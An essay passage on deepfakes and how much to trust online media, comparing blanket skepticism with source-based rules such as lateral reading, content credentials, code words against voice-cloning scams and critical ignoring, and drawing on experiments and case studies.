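Fact-checks shown directly after the video made people believe it even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations, though most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. Some participants read tips on questioning news sources and spotting fabricated stories before they watched, but the tips had almost no measurable effect. The deepfakes did not make Americans more sympathetic to the attack on the Capitol.

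The videos contained minor visual glitches, and their messages were so out of character that many people noticed something was wrong. A subtler fake might convince more viewers and do more lasting damage. People may also see the same fake many times during an election campaign, with little chance for its effects to fade.

### What a blanket skeptic can expect

Someone who adopts blanket skepticism may accept losing some true beliefs to be safe from fakes. These experiments suggest that such a person may lose those beliefs and still be fooled by some fakes.

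In the second John Carter experiment, the general warning removed about 58% of the deepfake's influence on guilt ratings and 28% of the real recording's. If it had the same effects on 100 similar videos, 10 of them fake, guilt ratings would fall by a total of about 14 points for the fakes and 62 points for the real videos. In total, the warning would therefore weaken justified beliefs more than four times as much as unjustified ones, and the fakes would keep about 42% of their influence.

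None of these studies followed people who had chosen to doubt everything, and someone with years of practice might be better at ignoring a fake than someone who has just read a warning. But a skeptic who still watches the clips may be unable to stop them from affecting their opinion of the people shown. If the bribery clip is a fake and appears the day before an election, a voter could disbelieve it and still like the minister a little less when voting. A voter who doubts everything equally would also doubt the travel records showing that the minister was abroad at the time.

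## Whether people doubt evenly, and who gains when they do not

One of the main attractions of blanket skepticism is that it seems to treat welcome and unwelcome news alike. But if people who try to doubt everything mainly reject what they already dislike, they may end up with fewer and more one-sided beliefs.

Suppose two parties have each had 50 genuine scandals, and a supporter of one of them believes 40 reports about the rival party and 30 about her own. If she becomes more skeptical and believes half as many of each, she believes 20 and 15, and the rival still looks a third more corrupt. If she applies her new doubt only to the reports she dislikes, she believes 40 and 15, and the rival looks more than two and a half times as corrupt.

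### Doubt about unwelcome news

Pfänder and Altay examined this unevenness in a subset of their meta-analysis, 31 samples from 14 papers. In a typical experiment, researchers first tested which party each headline favored. Participants then rated the accuracy of headlines favoring each side and stated their own politics. A headline that favored Republicans therefore counted as agreeable when a Republican rated it and disagreeable when a Democrat did.

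For agreeable headlines, skepticism bias (the extra error people make on true news compared with false news) was −0.20 standard deviations, a slight lean toward belief that could be due to chance. For disagreeable headlines it was 0.58, a clear lean toward doubt. The difference of 0.78 is more than twice the average skepticism bias across all the studies. People were more skeptical of headlines that favored the other side, whether true or false, but their discernment, or ability to tell true news from false, was almost the same for both kinds of headline.

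Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, found a similar pattern in 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged headlines true or false. Political agreement made both Democrats and Republicans more inclined to answer "true" but had no clear effect on discernment. Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, asked 1,353 people to judge fact-checked statements by Argentine politicians. Political agreement again affected people's general readiness to believe much more than their discernment.

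The two meta-analyses disagree about whether people err mainly by doubting news they dislike. Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too skeptical of such news but not gullible about news they like. Sultan and colleagues found no overall lean toward doubt or belief, which suggests that agreement pushes people toward belief about as much as disagreement pushes them toward doubt. The overall lean varies with the choice of headlines, so the gap between how people judge news they agree with and news they don't is the more dependable result.

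The gap may be fair. Hume thought people should weigh a report against the improbability of the event, and voters disagree about what is improbable. Suppose one voter starts with a 2% suspicion that the minister takes bribes and another with 30%, and both think the bribery clip is three times as likely to appear if he is guilty than if he is innocent. The first should end up at about 6% and the second at about 56%, although both gave the clip the same weight. Agreeable headlines may also just be more familiar, as Sultan and colleagues point out, and people in their data were much more likely to call a familiar headline true.

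### Whether warnings widen the gap

Pfänder and Altay's result shows that people doubt unevenly even when no one has warned them, but it can't show whether advice to doubt everything makes their doubt more or less even. To find out, researchers would have to warn a random half of their participants and compare how much the warning lowered belief in each kind of true news.

A warning could reduce belief in all news equally and still leave a reader more doubtful of news she dislikes. Suppose she believes 70% of true headlines she likes and 50% of true headlines she dislikes. If a warning lowers both figures by 10 percentage points, she ends up at 60% and 40%. Her doubt would become even only if the warning had a larger effect on news she likes, and "trust nothing" gives her no particular reason to doubt that news more.

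*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* treats "myside bias," the tendency to favor claims that suit one's own side, as separate from both discernment and response bias. Telling people to be more skeptical could therefore change their response bias without reducing their myside bias.

### Recordings from the war in Sudan

*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) examines how people reacted to actual and suspected deepfakes during Sudan's civil war. The war began in April 2023, when fighting broke out between the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti.

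In March 2024, the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted on X a recording in which al-Burhan seemed to order an attack on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organization, found that AI had generated it. Of the 106 most-liked comments that Mohamed analyzed, 82.1% expressed distrust of the recording or of Gould's account of it, and 9.4% expressed trust.

Most commenters were right to be suspicious, but few suspected AI. Suspicion of AI accounted for only 10.3% of the reasons for distrust that Mohamed identified. Distrust of Gould accounted for 37%, supposed factual errors for 19.2%, and support for al-Burhan or his side for 15.1%. In another 16.4%, commenters accepted the recording as genuine and rejected only what Gould said about it. One of them defended the orders, arguing that the buildings stood near military sites.

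The 10.3% seems to be a share of reasons, not of comments as Mohamed describes it, because each comment could have up to three reasons and the percentages add up to 100%. The figures fit a total of 146 reasons. If that is right, about 15 of the 87 distrustful comments mentioned AI, while 24 treated a fake recording as real.

Distrusting Gould could be sensible, since a foreign presenter had no obvious way to get such a recording. But one commenter accused him and his "fellow Jewish media friends" of supporting the Rapid Support Forces' crimes, an accusation based on prejudice rather than on his record of accuracy.

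In another case, few commenters believed a false claim of AI. In July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him talking with other political figures was AI-generated. Investigations found that the recording was authentic. Of 105 popular comments on his statement, 91.4% expressed distrust of it and 1.9% expressed belief. Many commenters thought AI couldn't yet produce the recording's overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Others relied on his reputation, and some said he was too unimportant for anyone to fake. The argument about overlapping voices may have been good in 2023, but it would be much weaker now.

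A rumor about Hemedti was more successful. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that he was dead and that any new footage of him was fake. Some said it showed a twin or a humanoid robot. Others said it was AI-generated, but deepfake detection contradicted them. Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumor. Of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of him after hearing the rumor, 47.4% distrusted the video or were unsure about it.

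Mohamed suggests that many people believed the rumor because they wanted it to be true, either as punishment for Hemedti or as a way to end the war. A third of the people Beam Reports asked said they felt happy at the news, but the published figures don't show whether they were also the ones who doubted the videos. The comments are limited evidence too, because nobody asked the commenters whether they believed the recordings, and the most-liked comments may overstate the popular view.

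### How liars benefit from doubt

Hemedti's opponents used the idea of AI fakery against him, but people can also use it to protect themselves. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, called this benefit the liar's dividend and described two ways deepfakes help someone deny the truth. A guilty person can fabricate a recording that seems to contradict the accusation, though others may expose it, or can simply call the genuine recording a fake.

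The second method works better as the public learns more about deepfakes, because people who know that any video could be fake are more willing to doubt a real one. Chesney and Citron therefore expect the dividend to grow in proportion to the success of public education. They add that this knowledge may give people "a convenient excuse" to reject true information they don't want to believe.

In principle, a denial alone shouldn't persuade anyone. A guilty minister has as much reason as an innocent one to call a bribery clip fake. If both would deny it equally often, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way about whether the minister took the money.

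In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work anyway, using five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned about a real embarrassing or insensitive remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response or a denial, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. Some denials stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and others blamed political opponents.

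Two of the experiments compared written reports with videos of the same remarks. The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations.

| Date | Evidence of the remark | Claim stressing uncertainty | Claim blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | no clear gain | no clear gain |
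| November 2022 | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | no clear gain | 0.14 |

The support politicians gain by calling a text report misinformation is large enough to matter politically. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of people who read the report with no response from the politician said they would not support that politician. Among those who also read either claim of misinformation, the figure was 32% to 34%.

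It is less certain that the claims worked by changing what people believed. In one later experiment, 44% of participants thought the politician had really made the remark, and the claims lowered that share to about 36%. The earlier experiments, which used vaguer questions, found no clear effect on belief. Some participants may instead have admired the politician for fighting back. The claims did only slightly better than a plain denial, and the difference could be due to chance. Liars may therefore have gained about as much from plain denials before anyone worried about deepfakes.

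These experiments provide some indirect evidence on whether messages that raise doubt affect some people more than others. When politicians responded to written reports by blaming opponents, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations among members of their own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. Stressing uncertainty also seemed to work less well on the other party. Neither difference was clear among participants who passed attention checks. People may have been readier to accept a denial from their own party's politician, but many also accepted one from the other party's. The experiments measured support for a politician, though, and a warning to the public might affect belief differently.

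### Whether video still resists denial

Video seemed to protect the truth fairly well in 2021, but in late 2022 blaming opponents worked even against video. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons. By then, only 8% of participants had not heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first experiment. The second experiment also came just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger, and it recruited participants from a different survey company.

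Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a larger effect in a later experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024, they showed a German sample of 182 people, mostly students, genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants read that the politician was allegedly drunk, then saw an invented statement in which the politician either apologized or called the video a deepfake.

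On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the first politician's leadership ability at 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. They rated the second politician's at 4.07 and 3.01. The deepfake claim also made people more likely to think the video was manipulated. Even after the apology, participants rated the first politician's video at 4.09 for manipulation, where 4 meant "undecided," so many were unsure about footage the politician had apparently accepted as real.

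But suspicion of the video explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Because apologizing means admitting the offense, and no group saw a politician stay silent, the experiment can't show how much of the difference was a gain from lying and how much was a penalty for confessing.

These studies suggest that video no longer reliably discredits a false denial. They don't measure a decline in its effect, because they compared denial with different alternatives and used different scandals and participants. They also all predate the current video generators. If people once rejected these denials because they thought video was hard to fake, the denials probably work better now.

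Some denials still fail because somebody knows what happened. In September 2025, reporters asked US President Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing objects out of an upstairs window at the White House. He said it was probably AI-generated, arguing that the windows there are sealed. But a White House official had already told journalists that the video showed a contractor doing routine maintenance, which settled the matter. Trump may have sincerely doubted the video, but he also told the reporters that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

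The official's explanation was convincing partly because it came from Trump's own staff and the incident was trivial. A minister's spokesperson is unlikely to confirm footage of the minister taking a bribe.

### Whether training could make doubt even

A defender of blanket skepticism can say that people who doubt selectively are failing to follow the advice, and that better training could correct them. They can also say, correctly, that trust is selective too. In the experiments that Sultan and colleagues analyzed, participants were more likely to accept false headlines that suited their politics, so a person who trusts by default may also end up with one-sided beliefs.

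People who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but they were also swayed somewhat more by whether a headline agreed with their politics. Sultan and colleagues urge caution about this second finding because the effect was small and some large studies haven't found it. It also concerns people's existing abilities, and training might work differently. Still, it gives little reason to expect that teaching people to think more analytically would make them doubt more evenly.

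Rewards for accuracy may not be enough either. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, note that rewards often greatly reduced political bias in earlier experiments on published statistics and debunked headlines, which suggests that some participants had been giving answers they didn't believe. Stein and colleagues then asked 1,344 American liberals and conservatives to judge 20 politically sensitive statements. Rewards did little to reduce political bias in belief about new misinformation. A newly posted bribery clip is more like these unfamiliar claims than like a published statistic, so a viewer who wants to be accurate may still judge it by party.

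People could also make their doubt more even by doubting less. A reader who believes 70% of true headlines that favor their side and 50% of those that favor the other could lower the first figure to 50% or raise the second to 70%. Pfänder and Altay recommend working harder to make people open to opposing views than to make them skeptical of their own side. Where most news is true, greater openness is likely to make people's beliefs more accurate, although they would accept some additional falsehoods from the other side.

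It would be fairer if people doubted footage of both parties equally, but guilty ministers of either party would still benefit from the liar's dividend when people dismissed genuine footage.

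## Rules of trust that do better than doubting everything

A reader can reject most fakes and still believe most genuine reports if the fakes come mainly from sources she can identify. Several rules of trust rely on this, though researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

### A feed with two kinds of source

Suppose a reader sees 1,000 clips in a month and can't tell real from fake by looking. Outlets she knows published 800 of them, and 2% of those are fake. Accounts she has never heard of posted the other 200, and half of those are fake.

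| Policy | Genuine clips believed | Fakes believed |
|---|---|---|
| Believe every clip | 884 | 116 |
| Believe no clip | 0 | 0 |
| Believe only the known outlets | 784 | 16 |

If she suspends judgment on the unknown accounts, she avoids 100 false beliefs and misses 100 truths. This is worth doing if k, the number of times worse a false belief is than a missed truth, is above 1. If only 20% of the unknown accounts' clips were fake, she would avoid 40 false beliefs and miss 160 truths, so k would have to be above 4.

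Doubting the known outlets as well would keep her from believing another 16 fakes, but she would also miss 784 truths, which makes sense only if k is above 49. So believing only the known outlets works better than believing everything or nothing for any k between 1 and 49, a range that includes Blackstone's ratio of ten to one.

She can also adjust her confidence instead of either believing a clip or not. If she is 98% confident in each clip from a known outlet and 50% confident in each of the others, her average Brier penalty is 0.066 (lower is better). Using one level of confidence for all 1,000 clips would give her a penalty of at least 0.103, and suspending judgment on all of them would give her 0.25.

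These rates are invented, and a real reader would have to estimate them. A faker who copies a broadcaster's logo may also get a clip into the wrong group. The 200 doubtful clips still include 100 genuine ones, perhaps the clerk's film of the minister taking an envelope among them, so the reader needs a way to sort them.

### Leaving the page to check the source

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar web page before studying it closely to find out what others say about whoever runs it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University described the habit after watching 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 undergraduates judge websites. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs, while the historians and students often stayed on a page and relied on its logo, layout or domain name.

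In one task, participants compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics with one from the American College of Pediatricians. The Academy is the main professional body for US children's doctors, and the College is a much smaller group that split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker considered the Academy's site more reliable, while most students preferred the College's. Both sites looked professional, so studying them closely didn't help much.

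In the best classroom test, published in 2022, Wineburg and colleagues had teachers in one urban school district give six 50-minute lessons on lateral reading and related methods. The 271 students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. The study didn't measure how many false beliefs the lessons prevented in daily life.

Searching online to evaluate a false news article can also make people more likely to believe it, by about 19% in five experiments reported by Kevin Aslett and colleagues. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. When a false story is new, few reliable outlets have written about it, so someone who searches for its headline may find mostly copies of the story.

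Lateral reading reduces this problem by starting with the source instead of the claim. A reader who looks up the account behind the bribery clip may learn that it has posted fabrications before. If she finds nothing, she has learned little about the minister and should keep suspending judgment.

### Tips that promote reliable news

Most media literacy tips tell people what to distrust. In 2024, Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Emma Hoes reported an experiment with 3,919 Americans. It compared tips that encouraged skepticism of false news, tips that encouraged trust in true news, and tips that did both.

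All three kinds of tips improved people's ability to tell true news from false. The skeptical tips mainly lowered belief in false news, the trusting tips mainly raised belief in true news, and the mixed tips did both, although the differences between the three were small. The trusting tips also increased trust in traditional media.

The researchers also varied the share of true headlines. The mixed tips worked best when 75% were true, the most realistic proportion they tested. The share is usually even higher in ordinary news, which favors tips that help people accept true reports.

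*Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* describes an earlier experiment in which tips on verifying information made people more willing to accept scientific information from reliable outlets they didn't know. Reliability labels on news sources have worked less consistently. In one study they improved the news diets of the 10% of people whose diets were worst, but studies have often found no overall effect.

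### Declining to judge

Most clips aren't worth checking. In 2023, Anastasia Kozyreva, Wineburg, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ralph Hertwig proposed "critical ignoring," which means deliberately choosing what to ignore. A reader can remove tempting apps or limit when she uses them, look up a source before giving it her attention, and refuse to respond to people who post to provoke.

Ignoring a clip is different from doubting it. A skeptic who watches a video of hens on a trampoline and wonders whether they are real spends time on the question and may remember the hens either way. Someone who scrolls past forms no belief about them that could be wrong. The difference matters more for political deepfakes, which can damage a politician's reputation even among viewers who don't believe them.

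Nobody seems to have tested the whole method, but a large experiment tested the effect of ignoring an entire platform. Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users before the 2020 US election and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. Deactivation had no significant effect on an overall measure of political knowledge. More detailed analyses suggested that people who left knew less about general news but may have believed less online misinformation.

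Those people gave up good and bad posts together, much as a blanket skeptic does. Critical ignoring should do better if a reader ignores anonymous accounts and keeps reading newspapers. But it is a poor rule for claims that affect her decisions, such as how to vote or whether to take a medicine.

### Calling back before sending money

People can check more carefully when the stakes are higher. If a familiar voice calls asking for money, the usual advice is to hang up and call the person back on a number they already have, never one the caller provides. In December 2024, the FBI also advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to verify each other's identity.

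The evidence for these checks comes mostly from individual cases. In 2024, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received calls from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. Earlier that year, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup was suspicious of a message about a secret payment, but a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues reassured him, and he sent the criminals about $25 million.

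The Arup employee was skeptical at first and then relied on how people looked and sounded. A code word works no matter how good the imitation is. Suppose 90% of real relatives would remember the word under stress, and 1% of impostors would know it. If a call has a 50% chance of being genuine, a correct answer raises that to 99% and a wrong one lowers it to 9%. A viewer's impression that a clip looks fake is far weaker evidence. In the study of students by Shykula and colleagues, that impression was only about 2.2 times as common for fakes as for real clips.

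A person can decline to act on a call without disbelieving it. Suppose a mother hears her daughter ask for $5,000 and is 95% sure the voice is real. Her expected loss to fraud is $250 (5% of $5,000) if she pays at once, while calling back first takes two minutes. She should call back, even though she believes her daughter is probably in trouble.

If she disbelieved the call, she would conclude that her daughter was fine and might do nothing. By her own estimate, that conclusion would be wrong 95% of the time. Calling back protects the money without making her give up a belief that is probably true, and she soon learns whether it is correct.

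### How signed records work

Someone who films an event can also attach evidence of where the file came from. The main standard for this is Content Credentials, from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describe the system's main parts, which work roughly as follows.

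1. A camera or AI program that supports the standard writes a record, called a manifest, of how and when it made the file and whether AI was involved.
2. It calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs the code and the record with a secret key. A certificate identifies whose key it is.
3. If someone edits the file in software that supports the standard, the software adds a signed record of the changes.
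4. A checking program recalculates the code. If it no longer matches, someone has altered the file. The program also checks whether the signer is on C2PA's list of trusted signers.
5. A website or app can then show a "Cr" icon that viewers click to see the file's history.

Adoption of credentials is growing. Leica sold the first consumer camera with them in October 2023, and C2PA reported in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates were using them. By May 14, 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance program. In July, C2PA announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee.

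In his slideshow, Adam Mosseri of Instagram called for "fingerprinting real media, not just chasing fake," BetaNews reports. Apple (2026) took this approach in September with Reference Image, a photo mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the camera sensor signs its raw data before the data leaves the hardware. If the owner chooses, Apple's servers later turn the signed data into a viewable picture that nobody can alter. The owner can edit the ordinary photo, but the reference image still shows what the sensor captured, like a film negative.

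Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so the signature doesn't reveal who took the photo. This would suit a clerk who has to stay anonymous, but the feature works only for photographs, and she shot a video. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* for photographers also covers only still images as of December 2026. However, the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* notes that Sony has built credentials into a professional video camera.

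### Why a missing signature means little

Screenshots and many uploads remove a file's credentials, so viewers often can't see them. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested this on September 21, 2026, by posting pictures and videos from ten AI tools to four platforms. Of the 17 files, 15 carried machine-readable signs that AI had made them. The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | Uploads | Labeled as AI |
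|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 |
| X | 17 | 7 |

When the researchers downloaded the posts they could retrieve, most of the original signals were gone. An exception was the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read, which hide a small amount of data in the picture itself. C2PA's guidance recommends combining credentials with watermarks of this kind and with a stored description that can match a copy to its original record, though each of these can fail too.

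Most genuine files never had credentials. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) criticized Samsung for adding them on its Galaxy S25 phones only to photos with AI edits, not to ordinary ones.

C2PA nevertheless advises people to be cautious with files that lack valid credentials. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people can treat missing data as suspicious only if genuine content carries that data. To see how much this matters, suppose half the clips in a stream are fake, and 1% of the fakes reach viewers with credentials that falsely present them as camera footage.

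| Genuine clips that reach viewers with credentials | Chance that a clip without them is fake |
|---|---|
| 5% | 51% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 91% |

In the first row, a missing credential barely changes the odds that a clip is genuine. A reader who rejected every clip without one would reject 95% of the genuine clips. A credential would still be useful evidence, because it would be five times as common among genuine clips as among fakes. For now, readers do better to count a valid credential in a clip's favor and draw almost no conclusion from a missing one.

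### What a signature doesn't prove

A signature can show which device or program produced a file, but not whether the file gives a true picture of events. If an actor impersonating a minister accepts an envelope in front of a camera that signs its footage, the signature will be valid. It will also be valid if the footage is real but the caption names the wrong man.

Sony's system checks that the subject was three-dimensional, to guard against people photographing a fake on a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't say whether the company's fraud checks cover such photographs.

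The standard also has security flaws. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined the C2PA specifications and several checking tools, and found that an attacker could replace the date on a signed file without detection. They also changed the location recorded in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking program approved by C2PA displayed the false location without a warning.

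In another case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon canceled the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been canceled. Genuine files can also fail verification. A signed image from Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

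Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. That advice fits the bribery clip, since anyone who wants to ruin a minister has a good reason to learn how to defeat C2PA. A valid credential is stronger evidence for a cousin's holiday photo, because hardly anyone would bother to forge a signature for it.

### Credits that creators write themselves

*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, November 2026) tested a fuller kind of record on an experimental social media site. Creators could state how and why they had used AI, attach the original picture and mark the parts they had changed. An automatic detector checked each image for AI, and each profile showed how often the creator had disclosed using AI.

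Fifteen viewers explored nine posts about the US-Iran conflict. Three had fully AI-made images, three had partly AI-made images and three had originals. Fourteen said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image, and 11 said the profiles helped them judge a creator's reputation.

Viewers judged whether a post was honest about using AI separately from whether its image was truthful. In 26 of 135 ratings, they were comfortable with how a post disclosed its use of AI but had little trust in the image. This is a sensible response to a creator who openly says AI drew an airstrike. It also means creators can't count on honesty to make their images more believable, which may discourage some from disclosing.

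The credits were less dependable. Another 15 people, acting as editors, each wrote credits for the same three images. They often described the same image differently, and one chose "audio cleanup" for all three, although none had sound. Nine people attached a supposed source picture to an image that came with no original. Six marked no part of an entirely AI-made image as AI-made.

These people had no reason to lie. A dishonest creator could admit to a small edit and hide that the whole scene was invented. A credit is itself testimony, so a reader should trust it about as much as she trusts the person who wrote it. The study also measured trust rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether the credits left viewers with more accurate beliefs.

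### Matthews on cynicism

The rules so far apply to individual clips. In *Deepfakes, Intellectual Cynics, and the Cultivation of Digital Sensibility*, Matthews worries that years of exposure to fakes may lead people to develop "intellectual cynicism," a settled tendency to see online video as worthless.

He distinguishes this settled habit from a cynical attitude to one source, which can be reasonable if the person remains open to evidence. Someone with the habit no longer notices when a video might be worth believing. Because they avoid or dismiss good videos, they rarely see anything that could change their mind. In a later chapter, Matthews and Kidd call suspending judgment about information from video "a counsel of despair."

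Matthews proposes that people develop a "digital sensibility" instead. He adapts the idea from Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, who wrote *Against Gullibility*), who argues that people can train themselves to hear speakers fairly despite their own prejudices. With practice, a person would see at once that some content deserves trust and some doesn't. She would notice whether a post's claims fit what she already knows and whether it follows the usual standards of publishing. She would also pay attention to her gut feelings, check facts and accept that she sometimes gets things wrong.

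He doesn't think people can do this alone. Friends should tell each other when they are being too trusting or too suspicious, more experienced users should help others, and platforms should flag deepfakes and correct false claims.

Matthews's diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy is harder to accept as it stands. AI can now imitate a professional layout and a sincere manner, and people's gut feelings about political news tend to favor their own side. Practice improves judgment only if people find out when they were wrong, which seldom happens on social media. The practice that Geissler and colleagues tested, by contrast, included feedback. Matthews's proposal therefore seems most promising where friends or platforms can correct people's mistakes, and where people focus more on sources than on appearances.

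### The costs of relying on sources

Checking all 200 clips from unknown accounts, at three minutes each, would take ten hours. Checking the accounts instead is much quicker. If 40 accounts posted five clips each, checking every account at the same rate would take two hours, and a reader with half an hour could check ten. In the simplest case, where half the accounts post only genuine clips, half post only fakes, and she sorts them correctly, she would gain about 25 of the 100 genuine clips she had been missing, without believing any more fakes. In practice, accounts mix the two, so she would do somewhat worse.

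Relying on reputation also favors organizations that already have one. *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* describes a digital literacy lesson that made people more willing to believe prominent mainstream outlets but less willing to believe lesser-known mainstream ones. A careful new local paper could lose readers this way without making an error.

This is a serious objection to trusting only familiar names. It is a weaker objection to checking sources, because a reader can look up who runs the local paper and whether its past stories were accurate. Checking helps people with no public record, like the clerk, much less.

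Known sources also make mistakes. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) recounts how major news organizations examined the same bystander footage after an explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital complex in Gaza City on October 17, 2023, and reached conflicting conclusions. The Associated Press later amended its investigation, CNN added an editor's note, and The New York Times acknowledged problems with its early coverage.

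The footage wasn't fake, so neither a detector nor a signature would have prevented this. A reader could have protected herself by noticing that good outlets disagreed and withholding judgment until they had more evidence. She also shouldn't count two outlets analyzing the same clip as independent witnesses.

Such work is becoming harder. Abu-Fadel reports that investigators have less independent footage from some wars and need more expensive software. The verification expert Henk van Ess warns of "hybrid" images that are authentic except for one detail, such as a badge on a soldier's uniform. If the share of fakes from known outlets rose from 2% to 10%, believing those outlets would still be better than believing nothing only if k were below 9, rather than below 49.

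### Where near-total doubt is right

Some kinds of message deserve almost no trust. Suppose that 98 of every 100 unexpected messages demanding immediate payment are frauds. A person who believes none of them avoids all 98 frauds and misses two real demands, which she can still confirm by calling her bank on the number printed on her card. Doubting every such message works well because most are false, acting on a false one could be ruinous, and checking is easy.

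Matthews and Kidd mention a related argument by the philosopher Heather Battaly that closed-mindedness, usually a fault, can be a virtue for someone surrounded by falsehoods, because it protects the true beliefs the person already has. This is plausible for a spam folder, but it would be dangerous advice for all of a person's news, because someone who wrongly decided that she was surrounded by lies would shut out the sources most likely to correct her.

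Urgency alone isn't enough reason to refuse to act. Suppose a stranger posts that a dam has failed upstream, and a resident thinks the claim has only a 20% chance of being true. If she can't reach the emergency services, she should still move to higher ground, because a needless trip would take an hour and staying could kill her. She thinks the payment demand is probably false too, but the cautious choice there is to wait, while here it is to leave.
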